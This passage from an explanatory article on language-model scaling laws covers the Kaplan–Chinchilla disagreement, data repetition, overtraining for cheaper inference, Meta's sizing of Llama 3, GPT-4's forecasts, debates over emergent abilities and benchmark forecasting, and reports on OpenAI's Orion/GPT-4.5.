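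The improvement in loss was much smaller. Perplexity on one set of Wikipedia articles fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a fall in loss of about 0.08, or 4%. Even this may overstate the improvement, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to include some of the test.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different vocabulary and a slightly different mixture of text. These were also the only two comparable runs at that scale. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment at 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size their own analysis recommended and one of the size the 2020 analysis recommended, and the first had a clear advantage.

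A model four times too large could still perform well, and Gopher was among the best of its day. But the extra size was expensive, and much of the expense came after training, because a model with four times the parameters takes about four times the compute to answer each question.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Both teams fitted their own data well. Their results differed because of how they had set up the small runs, and it took researchers several attempts to work this out.

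Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the 2020 study's different result. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually start it high and shrink it towards zero as training ends. The 2020 study used one long schedule for every model and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through it. The adjustments are still large at that point, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a version of the first explanation, attributing the bias to early losses from runs that had not converged.

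Later experiments mostly contradicted the learning-rate explanation. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its set-up piece by piece. They arrived at the Chinchilla law even with a constant learning rate, and traced the difference to three other choices. The 2020 study left the model's last layer out of its compute count, gave short runs a long warm-up period, and used optimiser settings that did not suit every model size.

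*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also considers how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because their curves looked cleaner without it. This table is a small share of a large model but can be most of a small one. By the formulas in the 2020 paper, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 has about 19 million counted parameters and 26 million uncounted ones. The largest model, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, has 1,475 million counted and 82 million uncounted. From the first to the second, the counted size grows 78-fold but the total size only 34-fold, so the best model size seemed to grow much faster than it did.

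Nearly all of these mistakes distort the smallest and shortest runs most. An error at the small end of a fitted line changes its slope, so its predictions get worse the further a developer extends it.

### How far a small change in the fit carries

The table starts from the same model under each fit and multiplies the compute by 1,000.

| Fit | Exponent for size | Exponent for text | Growth in model size | Growth in text |
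|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 155 times | 6 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 30 times | 34 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, one formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 24 times | 42 times |

Thousandfold extrapolations are routine in this field, and at that scale lowering the exponent by 0.04 makes the model a quarter smaller. The last row was a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an uncertainty range for that exponent of 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow next to the 0.462 to 0.534 from the fixed-budget method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, rebuilt part of the data and showed that the range could not be right. The fit had a numerical fault, which the Chinchilla team acknowledged. The corrected fit agrees with the other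 two methods, which strengthens the evidence for the rule of 20.

A power law also assumes a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw their trend bend slightly at high compute. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Only 19 of the papers published their analysis code, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether two models really differ or were only fitted differently.

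The training text also affects the scaling law. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 differently cleaned datasets to see how removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting change the curve. A developer that improves its data therefore has to fit its law again. The more recent *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits both benchmark scores and loss over the whole course of training, whereas the standard laws describe only the final loss.

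### When the text runs out

Everything so far assumes that a developer can always find more text. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), Lilian Weng, who formerly led safety research at OpenAI, separates laws for effectively unlimited data from laws for limited data, and puts both the 2020 law and Chinchilla's in the first group. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on the same text twice, and their formula has a single variable for data, D, which counts a token read ten times the same as ten different tokens.

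Large training runs can already reach this limit. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 5 trillion tokens of good text could train a model of 250 billion parameters. One pass through the text would take 6 × 250 billion × 5 trillion = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used five times that much compute to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The rule does not cover how a developer with only 5 trillion tokens should use the extra compute.

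Reading the text again is the obvious answer, and it works up to a point. In lecture slides from April 2026, the researcher Kaifeng Lyu sets out a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that converts K passes through D tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = D × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(K−1)/R*)))

R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an R* of 15, chosen here as a round number, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, twenty are worth about 12, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves a similar pattern for linear regression, a much simpler model than a Transformer. The first few passes count almost in full, then the benefit levels off, and it does so later for larger datasets.

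The formula treats repeated text as less useful than new text. It omits the risk that a large model will memorise text it sees many times, which lowers its loss on that text and raises it on other text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add a term for this overfitting, which grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to the text. They also add a term for ensembling, or training several models separately and combining their predictions. To keep large models from memorising, they use a much stronger penalty on large parameter values than developers normally apply.

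With those changes, loss kept falling as they added compute to a fixed dataset, and the best model size kept increasing. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, their law gives nearly 7,000 times the Chinchilla-optimal size, or more than a quadrillion parameters across the whole ensemble. This is a very long extrapolation, because they checked their training settings at 16 times the compute they had fitted, whereas 10^29 FLOP is more than 2,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3. The prediction that the best model gets larger is more believable than the exact size. When text is fixed, extra compute has to go into larger models or more passes over the data, so part of the 2020 advice applies again, for a reason that Kaplan and colleagues did not have in mind.

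### Training past the optimum on purpose

The compute-optimal split leaves out the cost of running the model after release. Developers pay for training once, but they pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. A developer that expects heavy use will do better with a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned this in 2020 and estimated that a model 0.6 times the optimal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

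That estimate allows a rough calculation, although it comes from the fit that later proved wrong. Let training the optimal model take 1 unit of compute and serving it over its lifetime take S units, for a total of 1 + S. The smaller model takes 1.2 units to train and 0.6S to serve. The totals are equal when S is 0.5, and above that the smaller model uses less compute overall. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter in use and 6 in training, so S reaches 0.5 when the model has served 1.5 times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla that would be 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 for each of a billion users.

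Popular products pass that mark quickly, and developers have moved a long way from the rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal, and that they do better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. The smallest has 8 billion parameters. If it was trained on the whole corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, it received nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla used. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of 77 billion parameters, which would cost almost ten times as much to run.

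Outsiders who judge such a model by its training compute will find it weaker than the scaling law predicts, because its developer accepted a higher loss in exchange for lower running costs.

### How Meta chose 405 billion parameters

Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, about 120 times GPT-3's and nearly 50 times that of the largest Llama 2. It used Chinchilla's fixed-budget method but fitted its own data. Meta ran small experiments at budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the lowest point. It then fitted a power law in which the best number of tokens grew as the 0.53 power of the budget, and extended it to the real budget, about 3,800 times that of the largest experiments. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

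That is about 41 tokens per parameter, roughly twice the Chinchilla ratio. A ratio of 20 would have given 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens. Neither ratio is universal, and the amount of text in a token also varies between models. Llama 3's tokens averaged 3.94 characters of English, up from 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same number of tokens held about 24% more text.

The extrapolation is also sensitive to small changes in the fitted exponent. Meta reports a multiplier of 0.29 and an exponent of 0.53. With those values, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which implies a model of roughly 600 billion parameters. To get 16.55 trillion tokens, the exponent has to be nearer 0.538. That difference of less than 0.01, which can be lost when constants are reported to two decimal places, changes the recommended model size by about half.

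The difference between 402 billion and 600 billion parameters may not matter much. The Llama 3 researchers found that their loss curves became flatter around the minimum as the compute budget grew, so a large model of slightly the wrong size performs almost as well as one of the optimal size. They relied on this when they chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. It also explains how the industry could be wrong about size for two years without the models being obviously bad, although GPT-3 and Gopher were further from the optimum than 600 billion is from 402 billion.

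Meta also used small runs to choose its training text. Its researchers trained several small models on each candidate mixture of sources and used the results to predict how a large model would do on that mixture. They then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture as a check. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

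### Forecasting a benchmark score

The next thing Meta wanted was a forecast of how well the finished model would do on tests. Besides the gap between loss and test scores, its researchers worried that small runs can be noisy and unreliable guides to large ones. They handled the forecast in two steps:

1. They measured how much probability each small compute-optimal model gave to the correct answers on a benchmark, and fitted a straight line relating this to training compute. This is still a kind of loss, but only on the text of the answers.
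2. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. For this step they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the small runs.

The Llama 3 team forecast a score by reading the expected probability for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP off the line and converting it with the curve.

Accuracy needs the separate second step because it changes in jumps even when the model's probabilities change smoothly. A model that raises its probability for the correct option from 5% to 20% has learned a lot, but it still gets the question wrong if it gives another option 40%.

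Meta shows the result for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It reports that the forecast, which extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute, "only slightly underestimates" the final model's performance, but it gives no figure for the error.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because ARC Challenge was close to its ceiling by then. The post-trained Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9% on it, and GPT-4 scored 96.4%. A guess in the mid-nineties for a leading model of 2024 would have been about right. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would have been a harder test, since the same three Llama models scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1%, but Meta published no forecast for it.

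The method also depends on having older models that are already fairly good at the task. Small runs sit at the bottom of the S-curve, where accuracy is little better than guessing, so without the Llama 2 models the researchers would have had little evidence of where the curve starts to rise. If no earlier model can do a task at all, there is no curve to fit, a problem OpenAI had already encountered with GPT-4.

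## GPT-4: a forecast loss and skills nobody forecast

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, its training data or the compute used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made from much smaller models, both of which came close. It also describes a task on which the smaller models' results suggested the wrong direction of change. Researchers have since tested more carefully whether a lower loss makes a model more capable.

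### The two forecasts

OpenAI could not feasibly tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error. It therefore built training software to behave the same way at every scale, and tested the software by predicting GPT-4's results from small runs. To predict the final loss, researchers trained models by the same method with about 10,000 times less compute and fitted a power law to their final losses. They measured loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss matched the curve's prediction. The extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude of compute, slightly more than the one Meta later used to choose the size of Llama 3.

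A low loss on code does not guarantee working programs, so OpenAI also forecast a coding score. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. For a group of problems, the researchers found that roughly

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the small models. This is another power law, this time for the logarithm of the pass rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.1 and a small model passes 10% of the time on every problem in a group, so that the left-hand side is 2.3. A thousand times the compute halves the left-hand side to 1.15, which is a pass rate of 32%.

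The small models used for this forecast were trained with about 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to chart. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

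Very low pass rates are hard to measure, and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The researchers could therefore use only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can forecast a skill only if small models already have it in a weak form.

### A trend that pointed the wrong way

OpenAI's example of a skill that was hard to predict came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). In one winning task, hindsight neglect, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether it was worth taking. For example, someone with a 10% chance of winning $1,000 and a 90% chance of losing $5 takes the bet and loses $5. The bet gains $95.50 on average, so taking it was the right decision despite the loss.

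*Agentic Large Language Models* explains why this task misleads models. The prompt begins with a few solved examples in which the result agrees with the odds, so good bets win and bad bets lose. The examples are correct, but they fit judging a bet by its odds and judging it by its result equally well. The final question is one where the two rules give different answers. A model that has picked up the easier rule, judging by the result, gets it wrong, and larger models can be more confident in this kind of wrong answer.

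OpenAI's earlier models became less accurate on hindsight neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had reported similar reversals a few months earlier. Anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have forecast that GPT-4 would be the least accurate yet. The surprise was welcome, but the smaller models' results showed no sign of the reversal.

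### Abilities that appear suddenly

A more common surprise is a score that does not move at all and then rises. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a chart, the score stays near the level of guessing across a wide range of compute and then climbs well above it. These are some of their examples:

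| Ability | Model family | Compute where it appeared (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Doing better on mathematics word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
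| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The last row shows how badly a flat line can mislead a developer. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on that test, Word in Context, even at its largest size. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. PaLM did clearly better than guessing, so scale was enough, though nothing in the GPT-3 results had indicated that.

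Wei and colleagues pointed out that these thresholds also depend on how a model is trained and designed. On many subjects in MMLU, the exam-style test, Chinchilla beat guessing with 70 billion parameters, while Gopher needed 280 billion, because Chinchilla's developers used the same compute better. Training LaMDA models to follow instructions made them worse on new tasks at 8 billion parameters and better at 68 billion, but another team soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design.

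Emergence is a weak argument for any particular training budget, because by definition it gives no estimate of which skill will appear or how much compute it will take. It is still a tempting argument for a large training run, since the next model may acquire a skill that no earlier one had.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right, so a model can improve steadily at each part and still score almost nothing until it is good at every part.

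The table below is an invented example based on their model. An answer is five or ten tokens long, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token. That is faster than real models improve, but it keeps the table short. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is that number to the power L, if the tokens are independent.

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right out of five, on average | Five-token answer fully right | Ten-token answer fully right |
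|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% | 37% |

The number of correct tokens rises steadily from the start. The share of fully correct answers stays close to zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly. For ten-token answers, the climb starts ten times later. The smallest model gets about one five-token answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, and its owner might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

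OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same shape. If the loss per token falls as a power of compute and a program needs many correct tokens, then the logarithm of the pass rate also follows a power law. OpenAI's forecast worked because it extrapolated the quantity that changes smoothly, then converted it into a pass rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its successors, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size when the answers had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. For LaMDA, whose jumps appeared on multiple-choice tests, the jumps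 disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one that requires an exact match. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because those two rules may be among the most common. In their most striking demonstration, they made sudden abilities appear in image models, where researchers had not noticed them before, by choosing a harsh enough score.

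### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Jason Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, replied in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for abilities such as arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A customer will not pay for a sum with four of its five digits correct. If the score that customers care about jumps, the model's value may jump too, regardless of how its accuracy on individual tokens changes.

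Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the scoring explanation still gives no way to predict which scores will rise sharply, or when. In principle a developer could forecast the loss on each token and convert it into a score, as OpenAI did, but the conversion magnifies errors, especially for longer answers. If the forecast loss per token is off by 0.05, the predicted share of fully correct answers is off by a factor of about 1.3 for five-token answers and about 150 for 100-token answers.

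A partial-credit score may also be a poor guide to how often models get the answer exactly right, even when it improves smoothly. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. Token edit distance, which gives partial credit, improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and it correlated poorly with the share of words that models got exactly right.

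Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two tests, MMLU and the similar Chinese test C-Eval, using accuracy and two smooth measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the result for LaMDA, where the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The most likely explanation is that the effect of changing the scoring rule differs between tasks and models.

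Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their original paper. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They still called this "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. The Brier score result for LaMDA partly answers that objection. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that they could not use loss to predict where a score would start to rise, and that remains true of most of the work since.

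The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether an ability should count as emergent if its scores jump on a pass-or-fail measure but rise smoothly on a finer one. For a developer planning a training run, the label matters less than whether anyone could have predicted the skill from small models.

### How often a task follows the loss

Emergence and inverse scaling could be rare exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often they occur. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of web text and tested all of them on the same tasks. Many researchers had used those results as evidence that task scores follow loss in a simple way:

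score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. The score is a linear function of the transformed loss, so the fit is easy to extend to a model with a lower loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho found a close fit of this kind for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, some scores got worse as loss fell, some rose and then fell, some were too noisy to show a curve, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat and then rose sharply in an S-shape. A line through small models is a poor forecast for these 28 tasks, but that does not mean that scale fails on all of them. Many were well-known tests, and models did improve on the S-shaped ones. The 39% also depends on how close a fit has to be to count.

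Even where a trend existed, apparently harmless changes could break it:

- **The text used to measure loss.** On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a description, models trained on two different web collections (C4 and RedPajama) followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked superior.
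- **The form of the test.** CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's set-up, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues.
- **The range of models.** Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's study, whose models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend appeared in Gadre's wider range.

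The researchers excluded a test of social common sense that both studies covered, because one version of the testing software had wrong answers marked as correct. Lourie and colleagues used only models that other teams had trained, and those in the Magnusson set had at most a billion parameters. Frontier models might behave more regularly, but developers have to make their forecasts from small models.

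### When equal loss means equal skill

A narrower claim about loss has held up better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on test questions. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and found that the relation followed

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

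E₁ and E₂ are the floors for the two kinds of loss, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then retrained the models, changing one thing at a time. The model's size, the length of text it could read at once and the optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the token vocabulary had little effect, as did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with earlier ones. But changing the training text shifted the curve a lot.

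Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, shows how large the effect is:

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
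| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two designs score nearly the same when trained on the same text. For models trained on different texts, ranking by loss on general text is misleading. Models trained on The Pile had the lowest general loss, averaged over five collections, but did much worse on the test questions than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU alone, the figures were about 4.5 against 2.2.

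Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than the share of questions that models got right. Their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet the formula fitted their loss on that test as well as it did on any other. Task loss can therefore fall smoothly for a long time before a model gets more answers right. The models were also small, and the study did not include post-training.

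*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence and calls the pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence, meaning that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. The correspondence can hold even when nobody can predict those abilities. Two models at a loss of 2.0 may both fail at addition and two at 1.8 may both succeed, though nothing about the first pair suggested that the second would. The correspondence is therefore compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks follow a simple curve.

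A researcher trying to improve a training method can use the correspondence between loss and ability without knowing what the abilities are. If a new design reaches every loss with less compute on the same text, it also reaches every ability with less compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they rescale their internal values. On several easy tests, both versions fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

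The same research found that small experiments are harder to do well than developers tend to assume, because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one took 256. Laws fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of models about ten times larger. Forecasts for even larger models diverged, because each set of runs gave a very different estimate of the loss floor.

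The correspondence fails when the training data changes, and developers change their data constantly. OpenAI and Anthropic each prepare their own training text, so their models could have equal losses on a shared test but different skills. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that small runs are now a sound way to improve models but a much weaker way to improve data, because neither the loss nor the task curves are reliable when the data changes.

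### Two attempts at better forecasts

If no simple formula fits every task, a computer can try to learn the shapes of the score curves from examples. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's test scores will change during training. They used 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training texts, with scores on 66 tasks for each run. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

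The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 for the usual method, logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. Hu and colleagues had even given the logistic laws an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The network also did better on tasks it had never seen than the logistic laws did after fitting to those same tasks. On MMLU, the logistic laws did only slightly better than guessing the average score from the training data, with an average error of 3.57 points against 3.87.

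Hu and colleagues attributed about 90% of the improvement to letting the network learn from past score curves, and the rest to the individual token probabilities. Adding the average loss gave no improvement. Two models with the same average loss can have very different errors.

The network also predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws and 50% by chance. That could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one, because the network needs data from the first fifth of the run. The tests covered only tasks with fixed answer choices, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the method's value for a frontier run is still unknown.

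In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how good a finished model a developer can hope for with a given amount of pre-training compute. They gathered results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them open models that many different teams had post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this near-best score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH set and 42% on GPQA (the graduate-level science test).

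They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard allows up to 4% of new models above the curve, twice the intended share. On mathematics, the curve kept moving up with newer models. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated near-best score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the same estimate rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

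Compute predicted the scores of the best finished models more reliably than those of base models, some of which scored lower than others trained with less compute. This fits the idea that pre-training sets a model's potential and post-training determines how much of it shows. But if a planner reads 83% off the curve, that is the score of teams near the top, and most teams will do worse. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training could lift the whole curve, as evidently happened in mathematics.

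### What a planner can conclude

A developer choosing between two training methods on the same text can compare them by loss alone if it has tuned both properly. If the training text changes, the developer has to test the models on the tasks themselves, because a model with a lower loss may have weaker skills.

To forecast a particular skill, a developer should first check whether its small models ever succeed. If they do, the developer can extrapolate the logarithm of the success rate, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, but should allow for much larger errors on long tasks than on short ones. If they never succeed, even in thousands of attempts, the skill may appear in the next model or may need a hundred times more compute, and the loss curve doesn't show which. If performance gets worse as small models get larger, that is also poor evidence that a large model will fail.

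General improvement is easier to forecast than any one skill. Zhang and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few underlying factors. Three factors explained about 95% of the differences between models, but only one rose clearly with pre-training compute. A planner can therefore reasonably expect a much larger training run to produce a model that does better on average across many tests. To promise investors that the model will master a specific job, the planner needs separate evidence, such as a smaller model that already does the job some of the time.

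## GPT-4.5: a much larger run with a modest gain

According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, every model OpenAI released in the nearly two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. Over the same period, the company was building a much larger model called Orion. It released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and within seven weeks it told developers that they would lose access to it. Critics of scaling still cite GPT-4.5 as proof that they were right.

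### Orion before its release

The first reports of trouble came in November 2024, in Palazzolo's story for The Information, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion thought it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes one employee from the story, who thought Orion was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding. Orion might also cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models, and the company was considering releasing it without a GPT name.

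An early result had raised hopes. A quarter of the way through its training, Orion was already about as good as GPT-4, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter summary of the leaks. This sounds like the start of a great leap, but a scaling law gives a more sober forecast, because the other three quarters of the run could only quadruple the compute. With an exponent of 0.1, four times the compute removes about 13% of the reducible loss. (The true gain should be a little larger, because the learning rate is still high partway through a run.)

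Anonymous employees partly blamed a shortage of good text. OpenAI had already used much of the good writing on the public web, so it added synthetic data, which is text generated by other AI models. The employees said pre-training on this data made Orion too much like the earlier models.

In December, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, described Orion as the project meant to become GPT-5, which OpenAI had expected to finish by about mid-2024. The company had already done more than one large training run, each costing roughly half a billion dollars. Staff departures and leadership changes had slowed the work further.

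### The argument over a "wall"

The leaks started a public argument over whether scaling had "hit a wall". Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) warned that the industry's billions of dollars in bets on larger models could fail. Altman replied that "there is no wall". Amodei said that Anthropic saw no sign of gains levelling off, though he admitted that they could stop at any time and that he wondered about this with each new model. An OpenAI employee quoted by Marketing AI Institute insisted that the pre-training scaling laws still held, and that letting models compute for longer before answering had added a second kind of scaling.

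The most influential doubter was Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence. He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that researchers were now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". In December 2024 he told a research conference that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", a line that Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI used as a heading. He argued that computing power keeps growing while the stock of text does not. He said there is "but one internet", in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), and called data "the fossil fuel of AI".

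Sutskever's argument is about the inputs to the scaling law, and the law itself could be perfectly accurate. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text. A developer that can't find that much will probably get a higher loss than the curve for unlimited data predicts. Sutskever's prediction has held up only in part. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before, but "as we know it" allows for new data and methods, which may explain the faster drop.

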